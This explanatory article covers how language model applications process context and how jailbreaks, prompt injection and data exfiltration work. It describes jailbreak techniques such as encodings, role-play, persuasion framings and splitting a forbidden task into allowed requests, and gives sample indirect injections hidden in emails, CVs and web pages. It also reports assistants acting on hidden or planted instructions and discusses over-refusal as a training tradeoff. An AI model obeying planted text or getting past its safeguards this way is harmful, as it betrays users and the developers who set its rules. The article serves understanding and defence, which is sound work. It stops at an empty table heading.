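# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data exfiltration through language models: how they are related

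## How language model applications read and act on text

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data exfiltration are security problems of applications that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The three often occur together, and people sometimes mix up their names because in each case a model outputs something that its maker, the application's owner or the user did not want. They differ in how the application gives text to the model, whose text it is, and what happens to the model's output.

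Most of this section uses a harmless example, in which a software company sells a mail program with a built-in assistant. The user asks the assistant to summarize the unread messages and gets a short paragraph saying that a colleague wants to move Thursday's meeting to Friday and would like an answer by noon, the dentist has confirmed an appointment, and a shop is having a sale.

### One sequence of tokens

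A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each step depends on the whole sequence so far, which is called the context. It includes instructions, the conversation, retrieved documents and the results of any tools.

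A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains how the chat is converted. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A template then joins the messages into one sequence and inserts special tokens, known as role tags, to mark where each message starts and which role it has. The template can also end the sequence with the tag that opens the assistant's turn. Without this tag, a model that needs it may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

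Role tags work because developers trained the model on conversations in that format. The tags are tokens in the same sequence as the messages, and nothing in the format separates one message securely from the next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream in which the tags are supposed to convey who is speaking and how much authority the text has. This matters for security because any text in the context can in principle influence what the model does next, as *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, explains (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

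For the mail assistant, the sequence contains text from several hands. The role names below are OpenAI's.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| General rules that apply to every application | Model provider | System |
| "Summarise mail in one paragraph. Ask before sending anything." | Application developer | Developer |
| The request for a summary | User | User |
| The messages from the colleague, the dentist and the shop | Third parties | Tool |
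| The summary, as far as it has got | The model | Assistant |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the provider or the developer places before the conversation. Users typically don't see it. Providers divide these instructions differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, separates system messages, which only OpenAI adds, from developer messages. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, the companies that build applications write in the system prompt.

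A role tag records the channel through which text arrived, which does not always show who wrote it. If a user pastes a web article into a request, the article gets the user's tag. OpenAI discusses a case in which someone pastes in an article on productivity, and the last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's mail and forward some of it. The assistant should help with the article, point out the instruction and ask whether the user intended it.

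### Safety training and refusal

After its first round of training, a language model treats a request for bomb-making instructions like any other text and continues it with whatever is likely to come next. Later safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. One common technique is reinforcement learning. Trainers sample answers from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from people, but they don't have to. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its model critique and revise its own answers against a set of written principles during training.

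As a result, the opening words of a refusal become much more likely than those of an answer after a harmful request, but an answer is still possible. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful response when the tester sends the identical request again at the ordinary randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models.

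Training can also go too far. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) observe in *IH-Challenge* that training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to comply with malicious ones, while safety training often makes it too cautious about innocent ones. Innocent and malicious requests can concern the same subject. For example, OpenAI wants its models to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for but to refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, and it accepts that a thief could misuse the first answer.

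A model may refuse a request because of its safety training or because of the developer's instructions. If the mail assistant declines to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, the refusal comes from the provider's training, and the same model would probably decline in any other application. If it declines to help with algebra homework because the developer told it to stick to mail, the same model would still help in a tutoring program.

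### Tool calls and agents

A model by itself only generates tokens. It can search a mailbox or send a message because the developer has connected it to tools, which are ordinary programs that the application runs for it. OpenAI describes the procedure roughly as follows. A system or developer message lists the available tools, what each one does and how to call it. To use a tool, the model generates a message addressed to that tool. The application runs the program, appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the tool role, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

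When the user asks for the morning summary, the model's first output is therefore a call to the mail search, which the user may never see. The application fetches the three unread messages and adds them to the context. The model then runs again and produces the paragraph that appears on the screen.

Suppose the developer has also supplied a tool for sending mail. The user can now write "tell her Friday is fine", and the assistant will find the colleague's message, draft a reply and send it. A model that acts through tools over several steps like this is called an agent. Each result stays in the context for later steps, so a message the assistant opened early in a task can still affect what it does near the end.

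An assistant's tools largely determine how much can go wrong. If it can only search, it can do little except show the user text, although data can still leave through a reply that the program displays with working links or images. If it has a tool for sending messages, it can act in the user's name. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. It also counts a web request containing sensitive user data as a side effect to minimize.

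### Four parties and an order of authority

Four parties have a stake in what the mail assistant does: the provider that trained the model, the developer that built the application, the user, and the third parties who wrote some of the content. Anthropic calls developers "operators". It calls the provider, operators and users the model's "principals", meaning those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Third parties, such as the colleague who wrote about the meeting, are not principals, though Claude should still be honest and considerate towards them. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a programmer builds a mail assistant for their own use.

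The provider, the developer, the user and the people who send the user email have different interests, even when all of them behave well. The provider does not want its model to write threats, even for paying customers. The developer pays for the model's use and would rather not fund homework help, though the user might want it. A shop that emails the user about a sale wants the sale at the top of the summary, while the user would prefer to see it last or not at all. A malicious sender might want to find out what else is in the mailbox.

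Providers train their models to resolve such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. According to Guo and colleagues, OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. This ordering is usually called the instruction hierarchy. In their example, a system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and a user asks for it, so the model should refuse. When two instructions are compatible, the model should follow both. For example, if a user asks for the mail summary in Spanish, the model should write it in Spanish.

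OpenAI's document extends the ranking at both ends. Root rules rank above all messages, and no message can override them, not even one from OpenAI. Tool results, quoted text, images and attached files rank below the user's messages and a layer of default guidelines. They have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Much of what lies between these two ends is adjustable. For example, OpenAI later explained that a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast, despite a default policy against abuse.

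Anthropic ranks its principals in a similar order but adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses some of the model's trust. The two companies agree on how to treat email. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them. Damianakis and Psounis compared several vendors' documents and caution that the tiers they extracted are a summary, not a standard. Vendors differ, for example, in how they rank the model's own earlier messages.

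Text can matter to the user even when it has no authority to instruct the assistant. The colleague's request for an answer by noon belongs in the summary and may be the most useful part of it, but the assistant should not answer her unprompted. If the user then says "do what she asks", the user gives her message some authority, and the assistant has to judge how much. OpenAI allows this kind of delegation. Its example is a coding assistant, which people expect to follow the instructions in a project's README file even though the file reaches the model as a tool result. A rule against ever acting on retrieved text, though simple, would prevent agents from doing much of what people want them to do.

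All of this describes what the companies are aiming at. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually express how far a model falls short under attack as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach their stated goal. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, uses the plain formula:

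ASR = number of successful attacks / total number of attempts

If testers send the mail assistant 500 hostile messages and 10 achieve the testers' goal, the success rate is 2%. This does not mean that a user of the assistant has a 2% chance of a breach.

The most obvious reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published jailbreak study, which sampled that many answers to each harmful request and scored only the most promising one. The study reported a success rate of 89% and compared it with 31% for a rival method, which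 was allowed one answer per request. Because the two percentages measure different things, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that they cannot be used to determine which method is better.

However, attempts on a real system are not independent, so the formula can also overstate the danger. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts at 17.8% each would have passed 99% by the 25th. Presumably the injection succeeded early in some test scenarios and only after very many attempts, if at all, in others, a difference that the average hides. With safeguards on, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts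 failed, so the rate depends on the setting as well as the model.

The measured success rate also depends on who was attacking. Damianakis and Psounis count the distinct entries to two public competitions, including LLMail-Inject, where contestants wrote emails to subvert a simulated mail assistant. About 2% of these entries achieved their objective. Contestants submit many failed drafts before one works, so the low rate would be little reassurance to someone targeted by a patient attacker. A user who receives no hostile messages does not face this risk. For a provider handling millions of interactions a day, even a small rate yields a steady stream of harmful outputs, as AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, points out.

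An attack's measured success rate depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when the test only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a second model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand.

### The three terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as write the threatening letter to the neighbour. Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user because the model gives it authority it shouldn't have, as when a line in the shop's email determines what the summary says. Data exfiltration here means the transfer of private data through a model's output to someone not entitled to it, as when a stranger receives the contents of the mailbox. These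 terms describe an attack's target, mechanism and outcome respectively, so one incident can be all three.

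## What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak gets a language model to produce or do something that its safety training taught it to refuse. It targets the model's training, so a jailbreak that works in one application may well work in others that use the same model.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more formal definition. A request *P* asks for "restricted behaviour", meaning anything that safety training taught the model to avoid. An attacker submits a modified request *P′*, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to *P*. If a model is asked how to make a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb, it has neither refused nor complied, and the researchers marked such outcomes as unclear. Their attacker could only use the chat, and could not see the model's weights, change the system prompt or edit earlier messages. They did not grade the accuracy of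 harmful answers, because they wanted to know whether the attack stopped the model from refusing.

Older attacks on machine learning mostly try to make a system err, for instance by misreading an image. A jailbreak instead gets a model to use an ability it already has.

### Why safety training can fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, which researchers still use as a starting point. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text. Once a reply has begun to comply, an abrupt refusal is improbable, so the model tends to continue.

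To test this, the researchers took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and added instructions about wording that left GPT-4 little room to refuse. GPT-4 complied with eight of the requests (25%), and with none when the instructions were reversed. In a second comparison of the same sort, it complied with seven (22%) against two (6%). The percentages are rough because the numbers are small, but they suggest that the content of the added instruction matters and not just its presence.

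The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model's first round of training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so the model may learn to read an obscure encoding from the web without ever seeing a refusal in that encoding. GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests when they were encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, almost never did, because it could not understand them.

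Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves. Safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains, and the conflict between objectives comes from what developers optimize, whatever the model's size. Patching individual attacks did not seem to be enough either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it also refused a harmless question asked in the same style. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked on Claude. The researchers could not inspect how either company had trained its models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

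Later researchers have refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and tries to make it more precise by asking which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because its safety training included nothing like the combination. Combinations were already the strongest attacks in the 2023 study.

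The attacks that work have changed more than the theory has. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 46,956 attempts each on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 using fixed disguises such as encodings and templates, which succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time, respectively. The attacks that still worked left the request readable but changed its setting to make it look like part of legitimate work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes such attacks under competing objectives. If that is right, developers have done much better at extending safety training to strange inputs than at resolving the conflict between being helpful and being safe. This is perhaps unsurprising, since many people who ask about fraud or malware have a good reason.

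### Hard cases

A model with no system prompt can still be jailbroken, because it has safety training to get around even though it has no application instructions to override. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and to 99.53% when it had the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat site. The first figure gives an idea of how well the training works alone.

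Whether the remaining failures count as jailbreaks depends partly on how the word is used. They meet the definition given here, because an input got past the training. Wei and colleagues applied the word only to modified requests and used unmodified ones as a control. Their distinction is useful when reading test results, because a model that fails on a plain request can do harm without anyone attacking it.

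A model that never learned to refuse cannot be jailbroken. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, for testing. If one of them writes malware on request, the output is as harmful as a jailbroken model's, but there was no refusal to overcome. Removing a model's refusals by altering its weights is not a jailbreak either, because a jailbreak works through the model's input. Franco used uncensored open models of this sort to write his attacks, so that refusals to write them would not distort the measurements.

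Suppose a garden shop tells its chatbot to discuss only plants and orders, and a customer gets it to write a history essay. This is a direct prompt injection in the sense used here, because the customer has broken the shop's rule. People often call it a jailbreak, but the model's safety training doesn't forbid history essays. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same distinction. It puts users' attempts to override developer instructions under prompt injection and attempts to defeat refusal training under jailbreaks. A request for a poison gas recipe would have conflicted with both the shop's rule and the safety training.

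The last case depends on what surrounds the model. Many providers run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Suppose a user persuades the model to give a harmful answer, but a classifier blocks it before it reaches the screen. The user has jailbroken the model, because its training failed, but not the system, because they received nothing. Success rates for the same attacks can differ greatly between the two levels. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers of this type cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% for an unguarded model to 4.4%.

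Companies do not always make clear which level they mean. OpenAI's definition refers to refusal training, while Anthropic's covers any deliberate circumvention of a system's safeguards. This difference became the subject of a public argument in June 2026.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model. Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable was released to everyone with classifiers that checked for requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity or biology. When they detected one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

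Shortly afterwards a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker described using several AI agents to write the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt.

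Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, and the classifiers operated separately. The company added that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

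Others accepted the claim. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

Both sides can be right, because they were talking about different levels, the model and the classifiers. Jailbreaking a model means coaxing it past its refusals, and Anthropic did not deny that this had happened with at least some of the answers. The screenshots did not show that the classifiers had failed. Outsiders have little else to go on, since a few screenshots are weak evidence of a general technique and they cannot check Anthropic's review of its own traffic. Anthropic's reply also made serious harm part of the definition, so a successful attempt that did no serious harm would not count as a jailbreak. That makes the word much less useful, because people would have to agree on how dangerous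 an answer was before they could tell whether a jailbreak had occurred.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a second, contrasting incident from the same week. Researchers at Amazon reported that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly enough to comply selectively, so it suspended both models for everyone. After government approval on June 26, a set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1.

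Here the request did get past the classifiers, but Anthropic was already offering the same underlying model to its partners for defensive security work, so the barrier was probably in the classifiers and not in the model's training. If so, the technique jailbroke the system but did little or nothing to jailbreak the model. Anthropic argued that the harm was slight. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also said that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had reached only into this margin. A new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work.

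By then Anthropic was using the word more broadly. It called the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far "minor". It distinguished these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

### Grading severity

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, separates the question of whether a jailbreak occurred from how serious it was. It grades severity by four criteria:

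- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic describes a draft of the scale in a separate post. The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0.

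Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that Pliny's examples contained only public information, a scale like this would still count them as jailbreaks but put them at the bottom. It applies only to cybersecurity, so it would not cover the answers about chemistry and explosives. Anthropic also excludes getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway. The draft is mainly Anthropic's work, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own products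 has an interest in low scores.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a testing company it hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model and found no universal jailbreak, but reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually, without telling the model the overall aim. Four of these ten sessions led to a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. Definitions of a jailbreak based on refusal fit these sessions poorly, because the testers obtained something harmful, apparently without making any single request that the model should have refused.

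### How developers and researchers measure resistance

OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. The results therefore measure jailbreaks of the model itself and probably overstate what an attacker could get out of ChatGPT.

In one static test, OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and recorded how often Astra refused to give unsafe help. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar attacks. Astra refused at high rates, and more often than its predecessors, but the attackers had written the prompts specifically to break earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. In another publication, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5%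 of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison also favours Astra if OpenAI collected those prompts in the same way.

The other test is a multi-turn conversation in which the attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts. OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much harder to meet than an average score, because even a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over many attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

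Franco's study is an outside test of Anthropic's models. He started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and had an attacker model rework them. Five judge models from different companies then assessed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The study used two types of attack on all three Claude models. In an adaptive search, the attacker keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once without seeing any reply.

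| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Both attacks, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall. Some of the differences come from how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned an empty response, which cannot be harmful, to 44% of attempts. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, Fable 5 lost nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search, but the gap under persuasion remained.

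Franco acknowledges that he tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 months apart with different attacker models, and a better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look worse. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because success by persuasion rose about eighteenfold between the two versions while success by search less than doubled. Anthropic's own reviewers also found Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. It therefore seems fairly certain that Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but not by how much.

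The absolute rates are less certain still. Of the answers sent to the judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful. If Franco had required all five judges to agree, the overall rate for Fable 5.1 would have been 4.11% instead of 8.19%. If two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1. No one has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small sample, Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with a refusal or a cautious, educational preamble and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening would have misclassified them.

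Outsiders also can't easily tell which level a test has measured. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, but 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Franco did not set out to test production safeguards, but Anthropic puts especially strict classifiers around Fable in several areas, including cybersecurity, and these may explain some of the difference.

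These figures may not hold for later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards. But the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was also a minor update, and it made the model more resistant to some attacks involving child safety and much easier to persuade.

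## What prompt injection is

A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model treats an attacker's text as if it had the authority to do so. Unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't have to make the model produce anything that safety training forbids. For example, a line in a shop's email might make the model put the shop's sale at the top of a user's summary. The summary is harmless, but the shop has decided what comes first, which was the user's choice to make.

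In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in something the model reads later, such as an email or a web page.

### Where the name comes from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to output a joke instead of translating. GPT-3 output the joke, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it.

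The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and argued that this was a security flaw. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, so anyone who wrote part of the string could try to change what the product did. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

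Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting whatever the user typed, such as a username, into a line of SQL. If that text contains SQL commands, the database runs them and may delete a whole table. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database never runs the username as a command.

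Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs for the two, and that injections in the data still worked. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language model design of the time.

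### Indirect injection

Most early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or reads mail, an attacker doesn't need access to it and can instead leave text where the application is likely to find it. The usual victim also changes, from the company that built the application to the user.

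The researchers demonstrated such attacks on code-completion tools, applications they had built themselves and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser, and hidden text on that page affected its answers. The researchers also described attackers who email their text directly to the target. They warned that an assistant able to both read and send email could pass an injection from one mailbox to the next.

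Attackers have since started trying email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. On the web, injections are spreading but still rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at over 12,000 of them, or about one in 100,000. They also cite a measurement by Google in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

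### A formal statement

Damianakis and Psounis also give a formal version of the definition. They write the model's context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩. For the mail assistant, the symbols mean the following:

- ***s*** is the system prompt, which here includes everything the provider and the developer wrote, such as the rule about asking before sending anything.
- ***u*** is the user's message, the request for a summary.
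- ***d*** is the data, here the three unread emails. It can also include web pages, other tool results and stored memories.
- ***x*** is the attacker's text, a sequence of *k* tokens from the model's vocabulary *V*. It might be a paragraph in the shop's email.
- ***T*(*C*, *x*)** is the context after the attacker has placed *x* in *u* (direct injection) or in part of *d* (indirect injection).
- ***R*** is the model's response to that context. It is partly random, so the same *x* can work once and fail the next time.
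- ***O*** is the attacker's objective, for example a summary that opens with the sale and leaves out the colleague.

An injection succeeds if the model treats *x* as an instruction with high authority and its response violates the rules in *s* or the original intent of *u*. If the shop's email makes the assistant send a message without asking, the assistant breaks the developer's rule. If the email only makes the assistant leave the colleague out of the summary, the assistant breaks no written rule but violates the user's intent, because the user wanted to know about the meeting. The model therefore has to work out what the user wants beyond what they typed.

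A function called JUDGE returns "true" when *R* achieves *O* in violation of those rules or that intent. The attacker is looking for the text that makes this most likely:

sup over *x* ∈ *V*^*k* of Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = True], where *R* ~ LLM(*T*(*C*, *x*))

The "sup" (supremum) is the highest probability that any text can reach or approach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, too many to try. Tests measure only how well known attacks work, so a low score does not rule out a much better attack.

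The formal statement is ambiguous when *x* is in the user's message but the user is not the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis call an injection direct when *x* is in the user's message, but they also assume that a direct attacker is the user. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks someone into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. It makes more sense to call this attack indirect, because the user is the victim and quoted text has no authority of its own.

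### Hard cases

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve them for interview. This is an indirect injection, since the recruiter wanted an honest score. Hiding the instruction makes the attack harder to notice, but it would still be an injection in large type. Lying about having a degree is not an injection, because a model that accepts the lie is still using the CV as evidence, as the recruiter asked.

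The same distinction applies to web pages. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price of a subscription as £52 a year. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden, including one to tell the user that the subscription was free. Software that extracts text from web pages generally ignores how the page looks, so four of the six reached the model as ordinary text. The instruction about the price is an injection. If the page had instead stated that the subscription was free, an assistant that repeated this would have been misinformed but would not have followed an instruction. The user would get the same wrong price either way. A model that resists every injection can therefore still repeat false information, and to avoid that it would have to check the page against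 other sources.

A false statement about what a task requires can be hard to distinguish from an order. In *INFUSE*, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for legitimate prerequisites of its task and carried them out alongside the user's work. Suppose a file merely states that some program must be installed first. If an agent installs it, it is hard to tell whether the agent obeyed an order or was just too credulous. Classing the case as an injection is somewhat arbitrary, although the attacker gets the program installed either way.

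The colleague's request for an answer by noon is not an injection, because she is asking the user and is not trying to manipulate the assistant. If the assistant replied to her without the user asking it to, it would make the same mistake as in an injection, but without an attacker. Whether a reply would be a mistake depends on what the user asked for, so a filter that checks only the email cannot determine this.

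*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a case in which the user's intent is unclear. Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that software could extract but that did not appear on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. The hidden text added to the work without telling them to disregard anything, and the user had in a sense let the document define the work by asking for answers to whatever it contained. But a teacher who hands over a five-question quiz presumably wants five answers. On that reading, the sixth problem is a harmless injection, because text that the user couldn't see changed the assignment.

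### The argument that the flaw is permanent

David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, uses the CV example in an argument against Willison's analogy. Many security specialists know SQL injection well and assume that prompt injection is much the same. David C considers this dangerous, because it leads them to expect a similar fix. The argument runs as follows:

1. A database handles instructions and data differently. Instructions are things the database does, while data is what it stores or uses in a query.
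2. A fix can therefore enforce the separation. With a parameterized query, the database can never interpret a user's input as an instruction, whatever the input contains.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.
4. Existing countermeasures, such as training models to favour instructions over data or marking which text is data, try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

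David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, but presents this as a probability ("very possible", "a good chance") rather than a proven fact. David C worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Few of the websites that adopted SQL had protected themselves, attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted safer habits only after a decade of data leaks.

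As an alternative, David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The mail assistant can search the whole mailbox and send messages in the user's name. The shop can do neither, but if a line in its email gets the assistant to do either for it, the assistant is a confused deputy. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C thinks a language model will always be confusable to some extent, so developers should plan for an attacker who can use every tool the model has. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

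### How often injections succeed

Whether training can make up for the missing separation is partly an empirical question, but the main recent tests give very different figures, mostly because they measure different things.

| Test | Attacks used | What the percentage means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
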